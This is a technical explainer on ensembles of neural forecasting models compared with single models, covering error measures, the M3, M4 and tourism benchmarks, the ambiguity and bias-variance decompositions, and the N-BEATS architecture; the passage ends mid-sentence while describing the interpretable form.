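# Ensembles of neural forecasting models: how they compare with single models on time series

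## Forecasting series, measuring error and combining forecasts

An ensemble forecast combines the outputs of several forecasting models, called its members, usually by taking the mean or median. Statisticians and economists call this forecast combination. The practice dates back to at least 1906, when Francis Galton found that the median of 787 guesses of an ox's weight was within nine pounds of the truth. In *Forecast combinations*, Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) credit a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger with popularising the idea, and report that nearly 14% of the forecasting papers published in 2021 were about combination.

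Whether combining many models beats using one, and by how much, depends on the error measure and the series, and even more on which single model the ensemble is compared with. The size of any gain matters because each extra neural network requires another training run.

### Series, horizons and models

A time series is a sequence of measurements taken at regular intervals, such as monthly sales or yearly births. The forecaster starts from the last known value, the forecast origin, and predicts the next H values, where H is the horizon. A point forecast gives a single number rather than a range for each future step, normally an estimate of the mean or median outcome. The lookback window is the stretch of recent values that a model receives as input, which need not be the whole history.

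Researchers test a forecasting model on the end of each series, which they hide from it during training. *N-BEATS* (Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the neural model of that name, follows a common scheme. The final H values of each series form the test set, the H values before those form the validation set, and everything earlier is the training set. The researchers use the validation set to choose settings such as the depth of the network, then retrain the model on the training and validation data together and score it on the test set.

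This scheme has a fixed origin, so each series supplies one test window. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, contrast it with a rolling origin, where the forecaster moves the origin forward and scores several windows per series. A rolling origin gives more evidence from each series but makes it easier to leak future values into training by accident. The collections described below use a fixed origin and compensate for the single window per series by including many series.

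A forecaster with many series can fit a separate model to each (a local model) or train one model on all of them (a global model). The distinction concerns only how the parameters are estimated. *Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods* (2022) points out that a global model may still treat the series as independent of one another, and that it normally uses only a series' own past to forecast it.

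Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020), in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, prove that a global model, which applies one function to every series, can produce the same forecasts as local models fitted to each series separately. A single function can map each distinct history to the forecast a local model would have made, and a local method would give series with identical histories identical forecasts anyway. The proof assumes that the function reads the full history. With a short lookback window, two series can share their recent values but differ earlier on, and a global model must then forecast them alike where local models could differ.

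Global models have a larger sample to learn from because they fit one function to all the series in a collection. A single series is often too short to support a flexible model, which is why, according to Montero-Manso and Hyndman, ensembles of simple models were the most widespread approach to automatic forecasting for four decades. Fitting series one by one also means choosing a new function for each, so for a collection of even moderate size, a global network with thousands of parameters can run less risk of overfitting than a simple method fitted to every series. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) notes that most forecasting studies now include at least one global model.

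Four families of method recur in the evidence:

- Exponential smoothing forecasts from a weighted average of past values in which the weights shrink steadily with age, often with added terms for trend and season.
- ARIMA predicts each value from the series' own recent values and recent forecast errors, usually after differencing the series to remove a trend.
- The Theta method splits a series into several lines with more or less curvature than the original, extrapolates each and combines the results, so it is already a small combination in itself.
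- A neural network learns a function from the lookback window to the next H values by adjusting its weights to reduce error on many training examples.

The first three are usually local. Neural networks can be local or global. Their early results as local models were mixed, and most are now global. Oreshkin and colleagues train one network per horizon, so a single member of their ensemble covers, for example, all 48,000 monthly series in the M4 collection.

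### Three measures of error

Errors in tonnes and errors in euros cannot go into one average, so forecasters divide each error by something that reflects the scale of its series. Write y for an actual value, ŷ for its forecast, eₖ for the difference between the two k steps ahead, T for the last observed time step and m for the number of steps in a season (12 for monthly data, 1 for yearly). The symmetric mean absolute percentage error divides by the average size of forecast and actual value:

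$$\text{sMAPE}=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\frac{100\,|e_k|}{\left(|\hat y_{T+k}|+|y_{T+k}|\right)/2}$$

The symmetric MAPE (sMAPE) runs from 0 to 200. Despite its name, it slightly favours models that overshoot, as Hewamalage and colleagues warn. If the actual value is 100, a forecast of 90 scores 10.5 and a forecast of 110 scores 9.5. The older MAPE, which the tourism benchmark uses, divides by the actual value alone. Both measures are unreliable when values are close to zero.

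That weakness led Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, to propose the mean absolute scaled error. It divides the model's average error by the average error, over the known history, of simply repeating the value from one season earlier:

$$\text{MASE}=\frac{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}|e_k|}{\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{j=m+1}^{T}|y_j-y_{j-m}|}$$

The formula printed in the N-BEATS paper differs a little, in that its denominator runs over the test period as well as the history.

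A model can have a MASE above 1 and still beat the naive rule over the same period. For yearly data, the denominator measures errors one step ahead, while the numerator may include errors up to six steps ahead, where forecasting is harder. Egrioglu and Fildes (2020) found in *A Note on the Robustness of Performance of Methods and Rankings* that the winning entry in M4 had a median MASE of 2.14 on yearly series and 0.69 on monthly ones, but comfortably beat the benchmark on both.

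The overall weighted average, which ranked the M4 entries, deals with this by dividing each measure by the score of a simple benchmark called Naive 2 on the same test data:

$$\text{OWA}=\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{\text{sMAPE}}{\text{sMAPE}_{\text{Naive 2}}}+\frac{\text{MASE}}{\text{MASE}_{\text{Naive 2}}}\right]$$

Naive 2 removes any seasonal pattern, repeats the last value and puts the pattern back. It scores 1 by construction, and lower is better.

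A yearly series might have the history 100, 110, 105, 115, 120, followed by test values of 130 and 125. A model forecasts 124 and 128. Yearly data have no seasonal pattern, so Naive 2 repeats the last value, 120.

- For sMAPE, the model's errors are 6 and 3. The two terms are 100 × 6/127 = 4.72 and 100 × 3/126.5 = 2.37, with a mean of 3.55. For Naive 2, with errors of 10 and 5, they are 8.00 and 4.08, with a mean of 6.04.
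- For MASE, the year-to-year changes in the history are 10, 5, 10 and 5, which average 7.5. The model's mean error is 4.5, so its MASE is 0.60. Naive 2 has a mean error of 7.5 and a MASE of 1.00.
- For OWA, the ratios are 3.55/6.04 = 0.587 and 0.60/1.00 = 0.600. Their mean is 0.594, about 41% below the benchmark.

When there are many series, the order of averaging and dividing affects the result. The M4 organisers, whose rule Egrioglu and Fildes quote, averaged sMAPE and MASE over the whole collection before dividing by the Naive 2 averages. Suppose we add a second, much more erratic series, on which the model's sMAPE is 22 and that of Naive 2 is 20. Averaging first gives 12.77 for the model and 13.02 for Naive 2, a ratio of 0.98. Averaging the two separate ratios would have given 0.84. Series with large errors therefore weigh heavily in a published OWA, and a model can do well on most series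 while its OWA improves little.

Rankings are sensitive to how errors are summarized across series. When Egrioglu and Fildes recomputed OWA from medians instead of means, the top two M4 entries swapped places, with scores of 0.8037 and 0.8048. The official winner had the lowest sMAPE among the top ten entries on only 18.5% of the series, though this was the highest share of the ten. A gap of a few thousandths in OWA is therefore very weak evidence of which model will do better on a particular series.

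### The M3, M4 and tourism collections

Much of the published evidence on neural ensembles comes from three public collections, each assembled for a forecasting competition. The International Institute of Forecasters distributes the 3,003 series of M3, which come mostly from business and economics but include 413 demographic series. M4 ran from January to May 2018 and used 100,000 real series, according to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition* page. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020) write in *The M4 Competition* that it aimed to replicate and extend the earlier competitions with far more series and more methods. Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues (2011) obtained the 1,311 tourism series for *The tourism forecasting competition* from tourism bodies and from academics who had used them in earlier studies.

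| Collection | Frequency | Series | Horizon (H) | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3 | Yearly | 645 | 6 | 28 |
| M3 | Quarterly | 756 | 8 | 49 |
| M3 | Monthly | 1,428 | 18 | 117 |
| M3 | Other | 174 | 8 | 77 |
| M4 | Yearly | 23,000 | 6 | 37 |
| M4 | Quarterly | 24,000 | 8 | 100 |
| M4 | Monthly | 48,000 | 18 | 234 |
| M4 | Weekly | 359 | 13 | 1,035 |
| M4 | Daily | 4,227 | 14 | 2,371 |
| M4 | Hourly | 414 | 48 | 902 |
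| Tourism | Yearly | 518 | 4 | 24 |
| Tourism | Quarterly | 427 | 8 | 100 |
| Tourism | Monthly | 366 | 24 | 298 |

Yearly, quarterly and monthly data make up 95% of M4, so accuracy on hourly or weekly series barely affects its headline average. That average weights every series equally, whereas the M3 and tourism averages that Oreshkin and colleagues report weight every forecast step equally, which gives series with longer horizons more influence. Monthly series are 28% of the tourism collection but supply about 62% of its forecast steps; in M3 the figures are 48% and 69%.

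The Tourism series are also more erratic. Using a standard classification based on how much a series varies, Oreshkin and colleagues count 51% of its monthly series as erratic, compared with 6% in M4 and 2% in M3. All or nearly all values in the three collections are positive, which avoids sMAPE's worst failures. Results on these collections do not necessarily carry over to data such as spare-parts demand, where most observations may be zero.

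### Better than which single model?

Suppose the forecast in the worked example, 124 and 128, was the mean of three members' forecasts. Member A forecast 127 and 127, member B 117 and 119, and member C 128 and 138. Against the actual values of 130 and 125, the members' mean absolute errors are 2.5, 9.5 and 7.5, and the ensemble's is 4.5.

Whether the ensemble is better than a single model depends on which model it is compared with. The average member is off by 6.5, and the ensemble's error is 31% smaller. Member A, which turned out to be the best of the three, is off by only 2.5, and the ensemble's error is 80% larger. But nobody knew in advance that A would be the best. If C had done best on the validation set, the forecaster would have picked C, and the ensemble's error is 40% smaller than C's. Papers on ensembles often report one of these comparisons in words that suggest another.

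The average member is the easiest benchmark for an ensemble to beat. The absolute error of a mean forecast cannot exceed the average absolute error of its members, so only the size of the gain is informative. (The error of a median forecast can exceed that average. If two members are off by 1 in the same direction and the third is exact, the median is off by 1 and the average member by 0.67.) *Combining Forecasts* (Armstrong, 2001) collected 30 comparisons with the average member and found that equal-weight combinations reduced error by 12.5% on average, with a range from 3% to 24%. Most of those studies combined expert judgements, surveys or mixtures of methods. In the five that combined only extrapolation methods, which are the most similar to today's forecasting models, the reduction averaged about 15%. All of the studies predate modern neural forecasters, and the 12.5% mixes several error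 measures, so it is better read as a rough order of magnitude.

Beating the best member is much harder, and results are mixed. In one case that Armstrong describes, two surveys of planned investment had errors of 4.4% and 4.0%, and their average did better than either, with an error of 3.5%. In another, three such surveys had errors of 1.9, 2.7 and 3.05. Combining them cut the error by 20%, from an average of 2.55 to about 2.04, which was still worse than the best survey. The best member in hindsight also becomes harder to beat as the ensemble grows, because among a hundred similar networks a few will score well on any given test set by luck.

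For a forecaster, the relevant comparison is between the combination and the single model they would otherwise have chosen with the information available at the time. Armstrong cites a study by Meade and Islam, who applied seven methods to 47 data sets and compared the combination with the method that had best fitted the past data. The combination was more accurate in 77% of forecasts. This is good evidence for combining, but the percentage does not measure how much more accurate the combination was, and fit to past data is a weaker guide for choosing a model than error on a held-out validation set.

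Choosing a single forecaster by past accuracy works well only if past accuracy predicts future accuracy, and the evidence on that is mixed. Among 12 American econometric services, the ranking for 1971 was negatively related to the ranking for 1972, so choosing the previous year's leader would have been a poor rule. But on 111 series from the first M competition, methods that did better in one round of tests also did better in the next. Sometimes other information can guide the choice. The survey with an error of 1.9 had covered 13,000 firms and its two rivals fewer than 1,000 each, so relying on the largest sample would have been slightly more accurate than the combination.

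Benchmark tables often compare one team's ensemble with another team's entry, which may use a different architecture and different training data and may itself be an ensemble. A lower score in such a table shows that one whole system did better than another. Measuring how much of the difference came from combining forecasts also requires the scores of the ensemble's individual members.

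## Why averaging reduces error, and where the reduction stops

An ensemble's squared error is lower than the average squared error of its members by exactly the amount that the members' forecasts disagree. Krogh and Vedelsby (1995) derived this result, now known as the ambiguity decomposition, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*. The proof takes a few lines of algebra and assumes nothing about how the members work or how accurate they are.

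### The ambiguity decomposition

Write y for the actual value, fᵢ for the forecast of member i out of M, and f̄ for the mean of the M forecasts. Each member's error is its distance from the mean forecast plus the error of the mean forecast:

$$f_i-y=(f_i-\bar f)+(\bar f-y)$$

Square both sides and average over the members. The cross term is 2(f̄ − y) times the average of (fᵢ − f̄), and it vanishes because distances from a mean always sum to zero. Rearranging what remains gives

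$$(\bar f-y)^2=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(f_i-y)^2-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(f_i-\bar f)^2$$

The left side is the squared error of the ensemble. The right side is the members' average squared error minus their average squared distance from the mean forecast, which Krogh and Vedelsby call the ambiguity. The ambiguity is never negative, so the ensemble's squared error never exceeds the members' average. The same holds for a weighted mean if the weights are positive and sum to one.

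If the actual value is 100 and two members forecast 96 and 110, their squared errors are 16 and 100, which average 58. The mean forecast is 103, which is 7 away from each member, so the ambiguity is 49. The ensemble's squared error is 58 − 49 = 9, lower than either member's.

Now suppose the forecasts are 101 and 110. The squared errors average 50.5, the mean forecast is 105.5 and the ambiguity is 20.25. The ensemble's squared error is 30.25, which is well below the members' average but far above the better member's squared error of 1.

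If two forecasts fall on the same side of the actual value, their mean lies between them and cannot be more accurate than the closer one. If they fall on opposite sides, the mean is more accurate than both as long as the worse forecast's error is less than three times the better one's. Wang and colleagues note that forecasters want ensemble members to fall on opposite sides of the actual value, but that they rarely do, because they usually learn from overlapping data with similar methods.

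A forecaster can compute the ambiguity before the outcome is known, because it depends only on the forecasts. The members' average squared error is at least as large as the ambiguity, since the ensemble's own squared error cannot be negative. Members that disagree widely must therefore be inaccurate on average. Close agreement does not guarantee accuracy, because the members may all make similar errors.

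### Correlated errors set a floor

The decomposition describes one set of forecasts after the event. Working out what happens as an ensemble grows requires an assumption about how the members' errors are related. The simplest is that all M members are unbiased, every member's error has variance v, and every pair of errors has correlation r. The variance of the sum of the errors is then Mv, from the members individually, plus M(M − 1)rv, from the pairs. Dividing by M² gives the variance of the ensemble's error:

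$$\frac{v}{M}+\frac{M-1}{M}\,rv=v\left(r+\frac{1-r}{M}\right)$$

If the errors are uncorrelated, the variance is v/M, which approaches zero as the ensemble grows. If r is positive, the variance falls towards rv but never below it. In the table, v is 1.

| Members (M) | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 | Share of the possible reduction achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.550 | 0.820 | 90% |
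| 18 | 0.056 | 0.528 | 0.811 | 94% |
| 180 | 0.006 | 0.503 | 0.801 | 99% |
| No limit | 0 | 0.500 | 0.800 | 100% |

The last column is 1 − 1/M whatever the correlation, so two members achieve half of the largest possible reduction and ten achieve nine tenths. The size of that largest reduction depends on the correlation. At r = 0.8 it is 20% of the variance, which reduces the typical error, the square root of the variance, by about 11%. At this correlation, going from 18 members to 180 lowers the variance by about 1%. Real networks do not have equal variances and equal correlations, so measured curves of error against ensemble size will not follow the formula exactly.

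We can think of r as the fraction of the error variance that the members share. Each member's error then has a shared part and an individual part, and averaging shrinks only the individual part. The shared part includes whatever no model could have predicted from the history. If a strike halves a factory's output next month, every member overestimates the output by a similar amount. Errors on test data can therefore be strongly correlated even when the models have little in common.

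Negative correlations between members would reduce the error further, but in a large ensemble the average correlation r cannot be far below zero. Because a variance cannot be negative, r must be at least −1/(M − 1), which is −1 for two members and about −0.11 for ten.

The formula also assumes the members are equally accurate. Suppose one member has an error variance of 1, another has 4, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The equal-weight mean then has an error variance of (1 + 4 + 2 × 0.8 × 2)/4 = 2.05, which is lower than the members' average of 2.5 but about twice that of the better member. In theory a forecaster could avoid this increase in error by choosing optimal weights, but estimating them introduces further error.

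### Bias, random seeds and model types

Members may also be biased. A member's bias at a given point is the difference between the forecast it would make on average, over all the training runs it might have had, and the actual value. Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005), in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, give the general formula, which they credit to a 1996 paper by Ueda and Nakano:

$$\mathrm{E}\left[(\bar f-y)^2\right]=\overline{\text{bias}}^{\,2}+\frac{1}{M}\,\overline{\text{var}}+\left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)\overline{\text{covar}}$$

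In this bias-variance-covariance decomposition, E is the average over training runs. The bars denote averages over members for bias and variance, and over pairs of members for covariance. If the members have no bias, equal variances v and equal covariances rv, the decomposition reduces to the correlation formula above. It omits noise in the actual values, which would add a constant. Brown and colleagues point out that an equivalent formula appeared in Markowitz's 1952 work on investment portfolios, where holding many shares reduces risk only to the extent that their prices do not move together.

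Adding members to an ensemble does not reduce its bias. Suppose a type of network forecasts 97 on average when the actual value is 100, and its individual training runs scatter independently around 97 with a variance of 4. One network has an expected squared error of 13, the sum of a squared bias of 9 and the variance of 4. Averaging ten networks reduces the variance to 0.4 and the error to 9.4. With a thousand networks, the error is still just over 9 because the average forecast stays close to 97.

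The members of some ensembles differ only in their random seed, which determines a network's starting weights and the order in which it sees the training examples. Churchill, Manns and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Modeling of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Ensemble Averaged Learning*, analyse K such networks that share an architecture, a training algorithm and a data set. Given those choices, the networks are independent draws from one distribution, so the variance of their average falls as 1/K. As K grows, the average converges to the mean output of the training procedure, which may still differ from the truth.

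Networks trained with different seeds are independent only when the training data are fixed. A different sample of history would have shifted all their forecasts together. If the variance due to the sample is s² and the variance due to the seed is t², one network has variance s² + t², any two networks have covariance s², and their correlation is s²/(s² + t²). Averaging over seeds removes t² but leaves s² and the bias unchanged. Extra seeds can therefore help a lot when training is unstable, but only a little when every run produces nearly the same forecasts.

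Different types of model can also offset each other's biases, but only if those biases are in opposite directions. Suppose the true value is 100, and half the members forecast 97 on average and the other half 102. The mean forecast is 99.5 on average, so its squared bias is 0.25, compared with an average of 6.5 for the members. If the second type instead forecast 94 on average, the mean would be 95.5 and its squared bias 20.25. That is below the members' average of 22.5 but much higher than the first type's 9.

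Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of this in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*. They define an ensemble's disparity as the spread of its members' average forecasts around the ensemble's average forecast, and show that the ensemble's bias equals its members' average bias minus the disparity. (Their "bias" is the squared bias in the example.) If all the members come from one model family, the disparity is zero and the ensemble is as biased as its members. If the families differ enough, the ensemble is less biased than the average member, though possibly more biased than the best one. Networks with the same architecture but different lookback windows or training losses can also have some disparity, because they come from different training procedures.

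In an experiment on Californian house prices, Wood and colleagues brought an ensemble close to the lowest error that averaging could reach. They trained regression trees, which predict by sorting cases through a series of yes-or-no splits, each on a random resample of the data, a technique called bagging. One tree with at most eight levels of splits had a mean squared error of 0.47, and an ensemble of 30 such trees had 0.35. Thirty trees of unlimited depth had 0.30, of which about 0.28 was average bias. The deep trees' disagreement had cancelled nearly all of their variance, so adding more trees could hardly have helped. The bias figure also includes any noise in the prices, because the researchers measured it against actual values.

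### Which error measures keep the guarantee

The scores in forecasting studies mostly use absolute errors, for which the ambiguity decomposition does not hold. A weaker guarantee covers many of them. A loss is convex in the forecast if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The average of two members' losses lies on such a line, and the loss of their average forecast lies on the graph underneath. Jensen's inequality extends this to any number of members:

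$$L\left(y,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}f_i\right)\le\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}L(y,f_i)$$

Absolute error is convex, so the mean forecast's error is never larger than the average of its members' errors. MAPE and MASE are also convex, because they divide absolute error by quantities that do not depend on the forecast. The inequality holds at every forecast step, so it also holds for averages over steps and series.

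The size of the gain depends on the error measure. For absolute error, the gain over the average member is 2/M times the smaller of the members' total overshoot and total undershoot. When all the members err in the same direction, one of these totals is zero and so is the gain. If the actual value is 100, forecasts of 101 and 110 have an average absolute error of 5.5, and their mean has the same absolute error. In squared error, averaging this pair gives a gain of 20.25 over the average member. An ensemble can therefore improve a lot in squared error and very little in MASE.

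A forecaster also cannot predict the gain in absolute error from the members' disagreement. For the earlier forecasts of 96 and 110, the gain from averaging is 49 in squared error whatever the actual value is, but in absolute error it is 4 if the actual value is 100 and zero if it is 95.

Wood and colleagues extend the exact decomposition to other losses that split cleanly into bias and variance, including the standard loss for predicted probabilities, but they do not determine which losses split this way. In *Bias-variance decompositions*, Heskes (2025) answers that question for continuous, non-negative losses that are zero only when the forecast is exactly right. Among these, only Bregman divergences and losses that become Bregman divergences after a change of variables split cleanly. This group includes squared error but not absolute error. Heskes adds that the losses in this group are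 sensitive to outliers, so forecasters who choose a more robust measure lose the exact decomposition.

Each loss in the family also needs its own method of combining forecasts. The method is the ordinary mean for squared error and a normalised geometric mean for predicted probabilities under the logarithmic score. Wood and colleagues show that an ordinary average of probabilities still scores at least as well as the average member on the logarithmic score, but the size of the gain depends on the outcome. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), which applies the ambiguity decomposition to AI forecasters answering yes-or-no questions, describes the gain as equal to the members' disagreement for any loss in the family, which is too broad when probabilities are combined by an ordinary average.

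sMAPE lacks even the weaker guarantee, because the forecast appears in its denominator. Above the actual value, raising a forecast increases both the error and the number that divides it, so each further unit of overshoot costs less than the one before. The graph bends downwards there and the loss is not convex. With an actual value of 100, forecasts of 101 and 110 have sMAPEs of 1.00 and 9.52, which average 5.26. Their mean, 105.5, scores 5.35, slightly worse than the average member. With forecasts of 110 and 150, the members average 24.8 and their mean scores 26.1.

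These losses are small unless the members overshoot by a wide margin. Below the actual value, the graph bends the other way and averaging helps. Forecasts of 90 and 99 have an average sMAPE of 5.77, while their mean scores 5.66. Averaging also usually helps a good deal when members fall on either side of the actual value by moderate amounts. As long as all values are positive, the mean forecast at any one step cannot score worse than the worst member. But averaging is not mathematically guaranteed to improve sMAPE, or OWA, which is half sMAPE, so any improvement has to be shown empirically.

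### The median, and members that fail badly

Jensen's inequality applies to means, so it does not guarantee that an ensemble that takes the median will do at least as well as its average member. The median minimises the members' average absolute distance from the combined forecast, just as the mean minimises their average squared distance, but its absolute error can still be larger than the members' average. Wood and colleagues describe this as a negative effect of diversity. The median's absolute error can be at most twice the members' average, because at least half of the members must be at least as far from the actual value as the median is.

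In return, the median is less affected by members that fail. If more than half of the forecasts lie within some distance of the actual value, so does the median, however far off the others are. Suppose the actual value is 100 and five members forecast 98, 99, 101, 103 and 400, the last because its training went wrong. The mean is 160.2 and the median is 101. The guarantee for the mean still holds, but it is of little use here because the failed member has raised the members' average absolute error to 61.4.

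The median is somewhat less accurate than the mean when no member produces a bad forecast. In a large ensemble whose members have independent, normally distributed errors, its variance is about 57% higher. This increase applies only to the part of the error that members do not share. With 18 members and r = 0.8, using the median would raise the variance from 0.811 to about 0.817. For networks with highly correlated errors, the median therefore protects against bad forecasts with little loss of accuracy.

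Averaging protects against badly trained networks, so its benefit depends partly on how often training fails badly. Estevez Moya, Martinuzzi and colleagues (*Understanding the superiority of multi-model ensemble forecasts through reservoir computing*, 2026) trained 157,500 networks on one series from a simple chaotic equation. The networks had the same settings but different random internal connections, and training adjusted only their output weights. A few performed extremely badly, and in a group of 100 the errors ranged over almost two orders of magnitude. The mean forecast was usually closer to the truth than most individual forecasts, because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled along the line on which the chaotic system magnifies them.

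If the networks' errors had been independent with a mean of zero, the error of the mean forecast would have been inversely proportional to the square root of the number of networks. Estevez Moya and colleagues attribute the departure from that rule to the few very bad networks. The series was essentially free of noise, so nearly all of the error came from the models. Business data, by contrast, have a large unpredictable component that no ensemble can average away.

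Studies of real forecasts do not settle whether the mean or the median is better. Of those that Wang and colleagues review, one found no significant difference, one favoured the mean and two favoured the median, including Galton's on the weight of the ox. A compromise is to drop the most extreme forecasts before averaging (a trimmed mean) or replace them with the nearest remaining ones (a winsorised mean). One study in the review found both methods attractive, particularly when the individual forecasts varied a lot.

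### Diversity against accuracy

Krogh and Vedelsby wrote that they wanted their networks to disagree, and the ambiguity decomposition shows that more disagreement lowers the ensemble's error if the members' average error stays the same. But most ways of increasing disagreement also make the members worse. If a forecaster adds independent random noise with a variance of 1 to the forecasts of ten members, their expected average squared error rises by 1. The ambiguity, which measures their disagreement, rises by only 0.9, so the ensemble's expected squared error rises by 0.1.

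Brown and colleagues identify the quantity that links the two effects. Call it Ω: the members' average variance plus the average squared distance between each member's expected forecast and that of the ensemble. Then

$$\text{average member error}=\overline{\text{bias}}^{\,2}+\Omega$$

$$\text{ambiguity}=\Omega-\left[\frac{1}{M}\,\overline{\text{var}}+\left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)\overline{\text{covar}}\right]$$

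An increase in Ω raises the members' error and their ambiguity by the same amount, so the two increases cancel. The ensemble improves only if the average bias or the terms in square brackets shrink.

Wood and colleagues express the same trade-off for all the losses their theory covers:

$$\text{expected loss}=\text{noise}+\text{average bias}+\text{average variance}-\text{diversity}$$

Diversity here is the expected ambiguity. More of it helps if bias and variance stay fixed, as they do when a forecaster adds members of the same kind. When Wood and colleagues compared ensembles of small and larger networks on images of handwritten digits, the small networks were more diverse, but the ensemble of larger networks performed better because its members were individually much better. Within each type, the squared correlation between diversity and the gain from combining was above 0.99 as members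 were added. It was only about 0.59 for ten trees of varying depth, where bias and variance changed too. A high diversity score is therefore a poor reason to prefer one ensemble over another with different members.

Deliberate attempts to increase diversity have had mixed results. Krogh and Vedelsby trained five small networks on 200 examples of a square wave and withheld a different subset from each. Withholding 40 examples per network gave the same ensemble error as withholding none, and in other set-ups withholding examples sometimes lowered the error and sometimes raised it. Hauptvogel and Igel found in *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024) that bagging made ensembles of deep networks less accurate on classification tasks. Random starting weights and training order already made those networks differ, and resampling left each with fewer distinct examples to learn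 from.

Another approach is to reward disagreement during training. In negative correlation learning, each network's training loss includes a term that favours forecasts far from the ensemble mean. With no weight on this term the networks train separately, and with full weight they train as one large network. Brown and colleagues report that tuning the weight gave significantly better results than simple ensembles. However, *Understanding the Role of Functional Diversity in Weight-Ensembling* (2024) reports that rewarding diversity in deeper architectures raised the members' bias and made the trade-off worse. *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026) reports that an intermediate level of diversity worked best on an image-classification task. These experiments show that the trade-off is real, but none used business or economic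 time series, so they do not show where the best balance lies for forecasting.

The trade-off also affects which networks to put in an ensemble. Suppose network A has a squared bias of 0.5 and a variance of 0.3, network B has a squared bias of 0.3 and a variance of 0.7, and training runs of each are independent. A is the better single model, with an expected squared error of 0.8 against 1.0. B is better in ensembles of three or more, and with ten members its expected squared error is 0.37 against 0.53 for A. Sollich and Krogh (1995), in *Learning with ensembles*, found the same effect in a simple, exactly solvable model, where large ensembles benefit from members that overfit their training data. A forecaster who tunes a network's settings on the validation error of single runs may therefore choose the wrong settings for an ensemble.

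## The N-BEATS network in its generic and interpretable forms

N-BEATS consists of one small unit, called a block, repeated many times. Each block makes a forecast from part of the history it receives and passes the rest to the next block. Oreshkin and colleagues designed two forms of the network. Blocks in the generic form learn during training which shapes to output, while blocks in the interpretable form can only combine smooth trends and repeating waves. The published scores come from large ensembles of each form and of both together.

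### One block, step by step

The first block's input is the lookback window, a vector x that is between two and seven times as long as the horizon H. The block processes it in four steps:

1. Four fully connected layers transform x. Each unit in such a layer computes a weighted sum of all the layer's inputs, adds a constant and replaces a negative result with zero (an operation called ReLU).
2. Two linear layers turn the output of the fourth layer into two lists of coefficients, θᶠ for the future and θᵇ for the past.
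3. The block multiplies each coefficient in θᶠ by a pattern H steps long and adds up the results. The sum is the block's partial forecast, ŷ.
4. The block does the same with θᵇ, using patterns as long as the input. The sum is the backcast, x̂, which is the block's reconstruction of its input.

In symbols, with A, a, F and B for the learned weights and v for the patterns:

$$h_1=\text{ReLU}(A_1x+a_1),\quad\dots,\quad h_4=\text{ReLU}(A_4h_3+a_4)$$

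$$\theta^f=Fh_4,\qquad\theta^b=Bh_4$$

$$\hat y=\sum_i\theta^f_i\,v^f_i,\qquad\hat x=\sum_i\theta^b_i\,v^b_i$$

The patterns are called basis vectors, hence the name "neural basis expansion analysis". The network uses the same weights for every series but computes the coefficients from the input, so each series gets its own mixture of patterns.

### How the blocks connect

Each block subtracts its backcast from its input and passes on the remainder. The network's forecast is the sum of all the partial forecasts. If ℓ numbers the blocks,

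$$x_{\ell+1}=x_\ell-\hat x_\ell,\qquad\hat y=\sum_\ell\hat y_\ell$$

Suppose the horizon is two steps and the lookback window is 9, 12, 11, 14. The first block fits a rising line, with a backcast of 10, 11, 12, 13 and a partial forecast of 14, 15. The second block receives the remainder, −1, 1, −1, 1. It reproduces that zigzag and continues it with a partial forecast of −1, 1. The network's forecast is 14 − 1 = 13 for the first step and 15 + 1 = 16 for the second.

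Oreshkin and colleagues call this arrangement doubly residual stacking. They tested it on M4 by removing its links in ensembles of 18 generic networks. Without the subtraction, OWA rose from 0.803 to about 0.82. When they also took the forecast from the last block alone, OWA rose to 1.03, worse than the Naive 2 benchmark. In *Meta-learning framework with applications to zero-shot time-series forecasting*, Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues (2020) argue that the links let the network adapt to each series while processing it, because what one block removes changes the next block's input and therefore its coefficients.

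The training loss compares only the sum of the blocks' forecasts with the actual values. It does not score the backcasts, and two networks with the same total forecasts have the same loss even if their blocks contribute different parts.

### The generic form

In the generic form, the patterns are themselves learned weights. The partial forecast is

$$\hat y=W\theta^f+b$$

where W has H rows and one column for each pattern. The network has 30 stacks (groups of blocks) with one block each. The hidden layers are 512 units wide, and the blocks share no weights. Counting the layer that produces the coefficients, the network is 150 layers deep. Most of that depth brings only small gains: going from one stack to 30 lowered the validation sMAPE from 11.15 to 10.94, and 18 stacks had already reached 10.95.

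Oreshkin and colleagues found no apparent structure in the learned patterns, and there is little reason to expect any. A block with patterns p and q and coefficients 3 and 1 outputs 3p + q, and so does a block with patterns p + q and p − q and coefficients 2 and 1. Nothing in training favors either pair, so the individual patterns have no meaning.

Nixtla's *NBEATS*, the documentation of a widely available open-source version, describes a simpler generic form that uses an "identity basis", in which the coefficients are themselves the forecast values. *A Review of the Long Horizon Forecasting Problem in Time Series Analysis* (2025) reports that this basis did better than the trend and seasonal ones in its own comparison. Nixtla recommends the interpretable form when data are scarce, because its restricted shapes keep the forecasts from following noise. The software's default network chains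 one identity stack, one trend stack and one seasonal stack, which matches neither published form. Its trend and seasonal outputs therefore describe only what the unrestricted identity stack has left over.

### The interpretable form

The interpretable form has two stacks of three blocks each. The blocks in the first stack can only output a polynomial of low degree p:

$$\hat y^{\text{trend}}_k=\sum_{i=0}^{p}\theta_i\,t_k^{\,i},\qquad t_k=\frac{k}{H},\quad k=0,1,\dots,H-1$$

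The settings listed for the benchmark runs use p = 2, which allows a level, a slope and one bend. The blocks in the second stack can only output a sum of waves, known as a Fourier series:

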